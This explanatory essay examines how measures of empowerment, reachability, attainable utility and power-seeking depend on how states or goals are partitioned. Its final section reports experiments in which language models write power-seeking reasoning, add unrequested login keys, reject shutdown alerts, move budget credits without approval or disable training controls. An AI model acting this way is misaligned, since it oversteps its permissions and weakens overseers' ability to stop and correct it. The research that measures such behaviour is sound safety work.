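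## How do working measures of option-keeping choose their states?

Some researchers build agents that keep options open for themselves or for the people around them. These researchers have to specify the states, because a program can't count an agent's options until someone tells it which outcomes to treat as different.

### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggest that an animal or robot with no particular task should seek situations where it could do many different things. They call the amount of control it has in a situation its empowerment. Measuring empowerment requires deciding when two actions have different results. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, they ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The same page ends up on view, but the reader sees and feels a different hand move.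 They add that a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, although you would never know it yourself. They therefore define what an agent does solely by what it perceives, which gives the same partition as Turner's later argument about an AI agent's interface.

We can treat the agent's next n actions as a message and the sensor's reading after the last of them as the signal that arrives. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that the reading S reveals, on average, about the actions A. It depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence of actions, so the definition uses whichever probabilities p(a) make it largest:

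empowerment = max I(A; S), over all choices of p(a).

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from the actions to the sensor. In a deterministic world, it is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can produce in n steps. Random detail adds nothing, because an agent can't send a message with a candy wrapper that lands in a random direction. But an agent that can point the wrapper in any of a million directions, and see the result, has about 20 bits of empowerment after taking the candy, compared with 1.6 bits for the choice between chocolate, a hug and a nap.

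Suppose a robot stands on a row of squares that ends at a wall. At each step it can move one square towards the wall or stay where it is. The table gives its empowerment over three steps with each of three sensors.

| Empty squares between robot and wall | Sensor detects only contact with the wall | Sensor gives the robot's position | Sensor records every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
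| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1.6 bits | 3 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 or more | 0 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

The measure is highest one to three squares from the wall with the contact sensor, and three or more squares away with the position sensor. Over three steps, the sensor that records every action can give 2³ = 8 readings anywhere, even when the robot is against the wall and can't move. Over n steps the measure is n bits everywhere, so it no longer favours any location, just as counting favours no action when the states form an evenly branching tree.

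Klyubin and colleagues tested how the sensor affects empowerment. Their agent moved on an open grid, where it could reach 61 squares in five steps, giving an empowerment of 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. If the sensor gave the positions of both the agent and the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 combinations of positions. If the sensor left out the box, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, that the better sensor lets the agent tell more states of the world apart but doesn't let it bring about any more of them.

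Salge and colleagues call the problem with the last column of the table the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because gods who know everything and can do anything have no reason to prefer one situation to another. Looking further ahead can have the same effect. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent with 100 steps can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 wherever it starts. Salge and colleagues describe finding the right resolution as an open research question. The choice of sensor can also guide an agent much as a goal would. They suggest, for example, that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could calculate empowerment from a location sensor alone.

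A finer sensor never gives less empowerment than a coarser one, so searching for the sensor that gives the most empowerment provides no reason to stop adding detail unless detail is penalised. When Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to design sensors, they applied a small penalty for each part. The sensors detected a substance that was most concentrated at the centre of a grid, and the best layout depended on where the agent started. For an agent that started some way from the centre, the parts clustered around the centre's location, but for one that started much further away, they formed a sensor that gave only a direction.

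A sensor in a continuous world has infinitely many possible readings. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor, which keeps the channel's capacity finite, and uses a matrix to select the parts of the future state that the agent tries to control. The noise works like a choice of measure. In the earlier example of two dials, one 10 centimetres around and the other 20, the capacities are 3.3 and 4.3 bits if the error in reading the pointer is spread evenly over one centimetre of the rim. Both are 3.3 bits if the error is spread evenly over 36 degrees. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes this kind of dependence explicit by defining empowerment only relative to a starting state, a number of steps and a function f that determines which outputs count.

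*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) objects that empowerment is also too sensitive to how a designer encodes the actions. For example, if the robot on the row needed two actions to cross a square, three actions would move it only one square, and its empowerment far from the wall would fall from 2 bits to 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) considers POWER a better measure, but POWER also needs a list of states.

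### Relative reachability

An agent can also destroy options by accident, for example by breaking a vase on its way across a room. To discourage this, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's present state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from s, which in the simplest version is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

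d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The agent's reward is its reward for the task minus a multiple of this penalty. The maximum with 0 means that making some states easier to reach can't compensate for losing others. In a deterministic world, as the Future of Life Institute explains, the penalty amounts to counting the states that the agent has cut off. (The formula then divides this count by the total.)

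Krakovna and colleagues tested the relative reachability penalty in small gridworlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. A simpler penalty for making the baseline state unreachable failed here because both routes do that and are penalized equally. Relative reachability worked because pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable.

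In the other grids, the agent's behavior also depended on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, which prevented a human from eating it. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, an agent with a discounted version of the penalty rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be broken. The agent avoided both mistakes when the baseline was the state that would have resulted if it had skipped only its latest action.

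These experiments varied the baseline and the form of the penalty, but always used the states the designers had given the grid. A different division would change the penalties. Suppose a robot can break a vase or burn a newspaper. If the model records only whether each is intact, there are four states, and either accident cuts off half of them. If the model also records which of nine places the intact vase stands in, and the robot can move it freely, breaking the vase cuts off nine tenths of the states, while burning the newspaper still cuts off half. If the model instead records which of nine pages the newspaper is open at, burning it becomes the worse accident. And if the model has one state for the intact vase but distinguishes a million ways the robot can arrange its broken pieces, breaking it cuts off only about a millionth of the states.

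Calculating reachability between every pair of states is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. Even in their small grids, Krakovna and colleagues estimated it from the states and moves the agent had experienced. For larger environments, they suggest using a set of representative states. They also suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, and learning these weights from human feedback. This could solve the vase problem, because nine positions could share the weight that one intact vase had. But someone's values would then determine how much each difference counts. A commenter in the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* drew a similar lesson from relative reachability, that a statistical measure over states means little unless human values have already shaped the description of the world.

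### Goals in place of states

Turner came to think that world states are the wrong basis for measuring impact. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us. And a $20,000 bonus would feel just as significant to someone who had no idea what the world is made of. On Turner's account, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want, which Turner calls their attainable utility. It doesn't matter how they divide up the world, provided they can represent what they care about. This condition rules out descriptions that are too coarse, but not needlessly fine ones.

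A designer who can't specify what people want can't calculate their attainable utility. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), therefore uses a set of auxiliary goals and penalises the agent for changing its own ability to achieve them. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

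R(s, a) − λ × the average, over the auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power or escaping a shutdown that would otherwise happen. Relative reachability is roughly the special case where each state has one auxiliary goal, reaching that state, and only losses are penalized.

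In the 2019 gridworlds, the auxiliary goals gave the states IID values between 0 and 1, as in the simplest counting argument, so the partition matters again. Suppose a patient robot can leave a vase intact or break it and arrange the pieces in any of c ways, and that we measure value by long-run reward per step. If it does nothing, it can still reach the best of c + 1 states, which is worth (c + 1)/(c + 2) on average. After breaking the vase, it can reach the best of only c, which is worth c/(c + 1). The average penalty is the difference:

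1/((c + 1)(c + 2)).

This is 1/6 with one broken state and about one in a trillion with a million broken states, so AUP with random goals over states is even more sensitive to this kind of splitting than relative reachability is.

Still, AUP passed all five gridworld tests, including one in which the agent could disable its off-switch, while relative reachability failed that test and one with a vase on a conveyor belt. Five random goals were enough to prevent the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, which suggested to Turner and colleagues that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. But AUP's better results are little evidence that goals work better than states, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and also penalised gains.

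### Changing the auxiliary goal

The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game in which cells live and die on a large grid. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn how to achieve random goals over individual states. Turner and colleagues instead trained a neural network to compress each screen into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary goal. For comparison, they also tried a random weighted sum of the values in a shrunken image. Both versions had to perform the same tasks, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not affect its task reward.

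The choice of auxiliary goal made a large difference on some tasks. In the easiest building task, the agent with the compressed screen caused 28 per cent of the side effects of an ordinary agent, while the agent with the random sum did only about as well as a second kind of ordinary agent. When the task was to remove red cells, the compressed screen reduced side effects by a quarter and the random sum didn't reduce them at all. But when new cells appeared at random, the compressed screen reduced side effects by 61 per cent and the random sum by 48 per cent.

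Making the auxiliary goals more detailed, by compressing the screen into 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, generally led to more side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that the agent learned the more complicated goals poorly. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also worked badly, which surprised them because more goals had helped in the gridworlds.

They also tested a penalty that measured how far the cells had changed from their initial state. It often prevented more side effects than AUP in tasks where only the agent changed the grid, but when cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. This supports Turner's view that change in the world's state is a poor measure of impact. But the single number AUP used instead still came from a network trained to reproduce screens, and that training does little to make the network register a difference that barely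 affects the picture, however much it matters to people.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested another source of auxiliary goals. A designer could train a factory robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use those skills as the auxiliary goals when giving it a more ambitious task. The position of a vase would count to the extent that it affected one of those jobs. This is a sensible way to choose a level of detail, but it relies on the designer knowing which jobs matter.

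### Language-model agents and human power

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies empowerment to agents that act through text. Instead of channel capacity, it uses the mutual information for the actions the agent tends to take, averaged over the states it encounters. Its formal model separates the environment's underlying state from what the agent observes, but its estimates are made from text, so they can depend on what that text contains. Suppose a sales chatbot picks one of ten messages at random, and the customer ignores whichever one it sends. If the later text includes the bot's message, it fully reveals the choice, and the bot scores log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A bot that always sends the most persuasive message would score zero at that point, because its message never varies.

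The paper uses empowerment as a proxy for general capability, because an agent with more influence over the future can expect more reward if rewards are uniformly distributed. That condition still depends on which states the rewards are distributed over.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the options of people who share an environment with a robot. It calculates a person's empowerment from the whole sequence of states that follows, not only the last one. Over T steps, with |A| possible actions at each step, empowerment is at most T log₂ |A| bits.

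Counting whole paths rather than final positions makes confinement look much less serious. Suppose a person can try to move in any of four directions at each of ten steps. On an open grid, every sequence of moves traces a different path, so the person has the full 20 bits of empowerment. In a locked cell of two squares by two, two of the four moves always run into a wall and leave the person in place, so each step has only three different results and the total is 15.8 bits. The prisoner therefore has 79 per cent as much empowerment as the free person. If we count only final positions, the free person can reach 121 squares (6.9 bits) and the prisoner can reach four (2 bits).

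An alternative is to define human power by the goals that people can achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes AI systems that try to increase a measure of human power instead of an ordinary reward. Based on an analysis of simple situations and a gridworld experiment, the paper concludes that such systems might be safer and still very useful. It also lists some unwelcome incentives, including incentives to manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes to stop people from pausing or destroying the system. It calls for tests with real people in large environments.

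In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the states come from the robot's model of the world, and each person has a given set of possible goals. The calculation starts with how well a person could achieve each goal, combines these figures into a measure of that person's power, and then combines the measures across people and over time.

How finely the designer divides the goals can therefore affect what the robot does. Suppose a robot can either unlock someone's front door, which would let them visit any of 10 places, or give them a choice of 1,000 colours of paint for their bedroom. The robot maximises the person's power, defined as the average of how well they can achieve each goal. If painting the room counts as one goal, unlocking the door makes 10 of the 11 goals achievable and the paint makes only one achievable. But if each colour counts as a separate goal,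 the paint makes 1,000 of the 1,010 goals achievable, so the robot will leave the door locked. As with the colours of buses, the designer could avoid this by asking people how much the difference between colours matters to them.

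## Which claims about convergence survive a change in the level of detail?

Unlocking someone's front door leaves them able to do everything they could do before, because they can lock it again and stay at home. Someone who only wants to read in the kitchen loses nothing, and someone who wants to go out gains. The case for unlocking the door is an argument from inclusion. One set of attainable outcomes contains the other, so a person with any goal can do at least as well with the larger set. The argument doesn't require counting outcomes or assigning probabilities to goals.

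Merging outcomes into larger cells preserves inclusion. If an agent can bring about every outcome after A that it could bring about after B, it can also reach every cell after A that it could reach after B, however we draw the cells. Merging can remove A's advantage, as when "at home" and "out" become a single state, but it can't give B the advantage. A comparison based on counts can reverse when the level of detail changes, as the candy wrapper example showed.

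Splitting a state can break an inclusion, though. Suppose that in the candy example an agent that waits can still go back for the candy an hour later. If the model has only the states candy, chocolate, hug and nap, waiting gives the agent every outcome that taking the candy would, and more. If the states also specify when the agent got the candy, "candy at noon" is available only to an agent that doesn't wait, and it is the best outcome under some goals. So an inclusion that holds at one level of detail also holds at every coarser level, but may fail at a finer one.

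### Four ways to rank power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses both kinds of comparison. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives it a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney compares positions by the sets of lotteries they offer. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a symmetrical distribution of the kind described earlier. This distribution also does not rule out any range of utility functions, and it gives zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally.

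Tarsney defines four relations and proves how a random agent will choose between options A and B when each relation holds. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the definitions, provided at least two states remain after merging.

| Relation | A gives more power than B if | A random agent | Does the relation survive merging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | is more likely to choose A | Yes, but A's advantage can become a tie |
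| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, so A can improve on each of them in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 | Yes |
| Permuted inclusion | A's lotteries include a relabelled copy of B's, and some others | is at least as likely to choose A | Not always |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's set | is more likely to choose A | Not always |

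The permuted relations allow one outcome to replace another, such as chocolate for candy, as Turner and colleagues' theorems about copies do. They therefore depend on how many states each side has. The other two relations compare the same outcomes on both sides. If A's outcomes include all of B's, then B is never better than A for any utility function, which is a stronger claim than one about random agents.

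Many pairs of options satisfy none of the four relations, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options can identify the likelier choice under every distribution over goals that treats outcomes alike. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first option, with an expected utility of 1 against 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless prefers the second, with 1/4 against 1/9. A distribution over goals can concentrate around either kind of agent and still treat all ten outcomes alike. So whichever option a ranking places higher, some such distribution makes the other the likelier choice. The same construction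 works for any number of outcomes from three upwards, so changing the level of detail doesn't avoid the problem.

### What exact detail does to inclusion

Tarsney uses inclusion to argue that survival is a convergent instrumental goal. A destroyed agent has just one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. The same reasoning applies to acquiring free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney says both arguments involve some idealization, and a more detailed description shows how much. An idle robot in a laboratory is a different outcome from a pile of wreckage, even if nothing else in the world differs. An agent that ignores a fact it has learned still has that fact in its memory.

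If the description of a world state includes every atom, two different actions will in practically every case leave different traces and so lead to separate sets of outcomes. Neither set then contains the other, so comparing the sets by inclusion can't show which action an agent will choose.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls a decision "small world" if the same outcome could follow two different acts, and "grand world" if every outcome specifies which act the agent chose. Suppose an agent can choose any prize for certain, or accept a mystery box that might contain any of them. In the small-world version, no goal makes the box better than every certain prize, because the agent can take its favourite. In the grand-world version, "a watch from the mystery box" is a separate outcome, and an agent that enjoys surprises may like it best. Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world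 decision, infinitely many possible desires make that act the only rational one. He thinks arguments about AI should use grand worlds because real agents live in a grand world. An agent that most wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the planet, and a small-world model can leave that preference out.

Gallow supposes that the agent's desires are random. The value of each outcome is independent of the others, and all the values have the same average, with deviations above and below it equally likely. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This result holds at every level of detail at which the assumptions hold, but it gives no act an advantage over any other in a choice between two.

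With three or more acts, one can still be more likely than the others to be best. If the values of outcomes follow the same normal distribution, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, because the average of several random values varies less than a single one. This bias depends on the partition. Suppose an agent can take candy, toss a coin for chocolate or a hug, or toss a coin for a nap or a walk. Taking the candy has a 37 per cent probability of being best, and each coin toss has 32 per cent. If the theorist also records which of four ways the candy wrapper randomly lands, and gives each an independent value, the probability that taking the candy is best falls to 30 per cent and the probability for each coin toss rises to 35.

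Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. In his example, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between prizes a and b, while an agent that changes them will certainly choose a. If outcomes record only the prize, the second agent's only outcome is also available to the first, so keeping the present desires is at least as good for every goal. If outcomes also record whether the agent changed its desires, this inclusion fails, and the comparison is between the better of two outcomes and a third. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, keeping the desires is better with probability 2/3, so the result again depends on counting outcomes.

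Gallow's third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. He derives it from the case of an agent that can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and he stipulates that outcomes include only the agent's choices and the prize it gets. He warns that this bias doesn't amount to self-preservation. If a safe option ends a game, while a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice between safety and roulette, the bias favours roulette. In an online discussion of a draft, he added that early steps which open up many later plans may also make the future less predictable. Two of his biases would then conflict, and he had "no idea" which would outweigh the other.

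### When outcomes are nearly the same

Exact inclusion is more than the argument needs. Usually it is enough that the agent can get something almost as good. Suppose we measure value on a scale from 0 to 1, and every outcome attainable after B has a counterpart attainable after A. Suppose also that all goals in some class value each outcome and its counterpart within e of each other. Then no agent with a goal in that class loses more than e by choosing A:

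best value after A ≥ value of the counterpart of B's best outcome ≥ best value after B − e.

If outcomes are uncertain, the same reasoning applies to lotteries and their expected values.

This argument doesn't require counting outcomes. If A has a counterpart for B's best outcome, it doesn't matter how many other outcomes B has. The argument survives merging, as inclusion does, and most splitting. Suppose a theorist adds detail that changes the value of an outcome by at most d under any goal in the class. The value of B's best outcome can rise by at most d and that of its counterpart can fall by at most d, so the limit on the loss rises from e to at most e + 2d, however many states the theorist splits each state into. Correlating the values of near-duplicates expressed a similar idea as a probability, but here the limit holds for each goal separately.

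The drawback is that someone has to specify the class of goals. If the class contains every possible goal, it includes one that gives "candy at noon" a value of 1 and "candy at one o'clock" a value of 0. The limit e is then 1, which rules nothing out. Only exact inclusion gives e = 0 for every goal. A theorist who leaves out goals that depend heavily on the time is making an assumption about agents and has to defend it.

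The argument also shows less than counting outcomes would, if counting worked. An agent that wants candy and slightly prefers to have it early will take it at once, even though it would lose almost nothing by waiting. To predict that the agent chooses A, we also need to know that A offers it something better. Without knowing this, we can still say that the agent has no strong reason to refuse A, so even a modest benefit would be enough for it to choose A.

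### Money, computing power and near-absolute power

Money shows why the argument needs counterparts. Someone with £1,000 can buy anything that someone with £100 can buy, but will have £900 more left over, so the two outcomes are never the same. If a goal doesn't depend on leftover money, this difference doesn't matter. The same is true of spare computing power, which can sit idle. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may give an agent more power in the sense of interiority, because they help with whatever it wants, but calls this "quite a bit of idealization". In terms of counterparts, the idealization is to consider only goals for which leftovers do no harm. This excludes the goals of a monk who has taken a vow of poverty and those of an AI system that aims to use as little electricity as possible.

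Having a resource is also different from getting it, which can take time. Suppose an agent with a 1,000-hour project would have to spend an hour obtaining more processors. For goals that lose at most a thousandth of their value when the project finishes an hour late, e is 0.001, and the processors are worth getting even if they help only a little. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. An hour's delay matters a great deal to that agent, so its goal is not in this class.

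Thorstad says that money would help with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Buying a house with savings has a counterpart in buying the same house after robbing a bank, and most of us don't value the two almost equally. The same would be true of an AI system that could get resources by taking control of humanity, unless it cared very little about what happened to humanity.

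Tarsney defines absolute power, the extreme case, as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better than to have it. He adds that absolute power is "arguably impossible, if outcomes are individuated finely enough", since no agent could choose the position of every atom. But he says that nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, is nearly as attractive.

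That reply doesn't quite work when the outcomes are microstates. An agent that could arrange the world's cities, factories and armies exactly as it liked would have absolute power over the world's large-scale features, but it would still have practically no chance of producing any particular microstate.

The counterpart argument applies to an agent that can bring about any macrostate it chooses with probability at least 1 − δ, and whose goal never values two microstates of the same macrostate more than e apart. If the agent chooses the macrostate that contains its favourite microstate, its expected value is within e + δ of the best value any possible world could give it. With δ = 0.01 and e = 0.02, no other position could be worth over 0.03 more to the agent, whichever macrostate it likes best. If the agent's goal concerns a single bit in a computer's memory, the macrostate description must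 include that bit, but no goal in the class requires counting microstates.

The most secure form of the claim that agents want power applies only to agents with a real chance of getting nearly all of it. Tarsney says even these agents may not seek it if their prospects are already very good or if trying would mean giving up a lot. He thinks the theory may tell us little about a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. Gaining power in his sense also needn't reduce anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

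### An agent acts on the values it has

Thorstad's main objection to permuted goals would apply even if everyone agreed on what the states are. In his example from Turner and colleagues' model, an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and no other state more than 2, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state in either room produces an agent that avoids shutdown. Thorstad accepts this but calls it motivationally inert, because an agent maximises its own values and isn't affected by what most rearrangements of them would favour.

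The permuted versions would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values helping at 1 and robbery at −100. He might have been different in many ways if he had grown up elsewhere, but he couldn't easily have ended up with these two values reversed. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime ranks first in 18 of the 24 possible rearrangements, up from one of two, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

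This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from the fraction of an orbit. It is weaker if we don't know what values training will produce, because unreliable training could have given the agent many other sets of values. But we would then need to know which other sets were likely, and we have no reason to expect them to be rearrangements of the actual one. The counterpart argument avoids this problem because it concerns the agent's actual goal, though it applies only if that goal belongs to the class.

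### Does it help to study trained agents?

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped a different assumption, that agents choose optimally. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a training process that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some swap turns every setting that favours the first set into a setting that favours the second. If n swaps do this and never produce the same new setting twice, at least n times as many rearranged settings favour the second set as favour the first.

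The procedure doesn't have to maximise anything. In one example, its setting is a number from 1 to 6, and it picks the first set of outcomes if the number is 1 and the second set otherwise. Five times as many settings therefore lead to the second set as to the first.

The main application is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. Turner and Tadepalli first consider an agent that gets a reward for whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more final screens are possible if the agent has left the first room, since it may have more points, different items or a different room in view. Most rearrangements of the rewards therefore favour leaving. This result still depends on counting screens, so enough trivial variety in the first room could reverse it. An agent that picks one of the possible final screens at random also tends to leave the first room,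 only because most of those screens require leaving.

Their second version rewards the agent for the items it holds at the end, with a positive weight for each kind. In the first room, the agent can finish with nothing or with a key. If it can explore three more rooms, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. Turner and Tadepalli argue that swapping the weights of the key and the sword retargets the training process. But the example doesn't need a swap. For each collection of items available in the first room, there is a collection outside with the same items and a sword as well, and positive weights always make the larger collection worth more. Leaving is better under every such reward, however we divide up the screens. The whole argument rests on the class of goals, those that put a positive weight on every item, and on the training process being good enough to find the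 sword. (DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room.)

Moving to trained agents replaces the assumption of optimal play but doesn't by itself solve the partition problem. A theorist still has to specify the outcomes, the settings and which rearrangements count as plausible. For a real training process, the code defines the reward function, so at least its adjustable parts are definite.

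But the reward function may not describe the trained agent's goal. A footnote in the paper cites a 2022 essay in which Turner argues that reward changes a network during training without becoming the network's goal. Turner has since called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. So the theorem's "most settings" claim is about most training signals. To extend it to most goals, we would need to know which goals each signal produces, and Turner and Tadepalli present their thoughts on this as speculation.

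### Experiments on language models

Experiments can show how training changes a particular model without relying on any theory of outcomes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, taken from successive points in its later training. Each version answered the same 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judged whether the answers contained power-seeking reasoning. Before reinforcement learning and preference training, 19 of the 76 answers did. The number rose to 35 after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and fell to 9 in the final version.

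The scenarios offered the model the same outcomes throughout, so no count of those outcomes can explain why the rate nearly doubled and then fell by three quarters. The exact figures are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers, and on 55 per cent near the peak. The experiment measured what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do with access to real systems.

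In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models control of an isolated Linux computer. The models completed 2,800 routine jobs, such as configuring a server or finding the process that used the most processor time. The researchers looked for steps that went beyond the job, like adding a key that would let the model log in again later. An AI judge flagged 51 of the jobs, and human reviewers upheld 40, or 1.4 per cent of the total. The corrected rate ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent across the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, which seemed to be partly due to the model imagining instructions for jobs it hadn't yet received. Warning the models that they would be terminated if they passed too few tests didn't raise the overall rate, which was 2 per cent without the warning and 1 per cent with it.

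The same experiment produced a much higher figure for apparent resistance to shutdown. Partway through some runs, the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its work, with a code that the original instructions had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, mostly because it took them for attempts at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. Azarm and colleagues scored this separately, as resistance to goal modification. Their headline result would have been very different if they had counted it as power-seeking. The models refused the alerts however the refusals are classified, but this is poor evidence for convergence. The alerts came as ordinary user messages, and a cautious system with no wish to survive might also demand better proof.

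Researchers have to vary how useful a forbidden step is to find out whether a model takes it for that reason. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko did this in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) with ten models and seven office-like tasks. In one task, a company's cloud services are about to slow down because the budget is short. The model can reduce usage and request more money, or it can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the model can save a training run by the official route or disable the controls that are about to stop the run. Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

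The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. In the ordinary version, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, they took it in 37 of 210. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the rate was about 8 per cent if it was useful and under 1 per cent if it was useless. Describing the task as critical made no difference. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

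The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the most informative result, because permission was the same in both and only usefulness changed. It supports the view that some models take shortcuts as a means to an end. The only partition of outcomes it needs is between completing the task and failing, which the task itself defines. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues checked the records of the 86 cases and found that the model had tried the official route first in 74 of them, which fits the same explanation. They also note that earlier reports of models sabotaging their own shutdown may largely reflect ambiguous instructions.

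None of this establishes a tendency across most goals, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say. Researchers chose the seven tasks the models pursued, and three of those tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. A benchmark with only those three would have given a rate of about 10 per cent, and one with only the other four about 1.4 per cent. To estimate the rate for "most tasks", someone would have to decide what counts as a separate task and how much weight each deserves.
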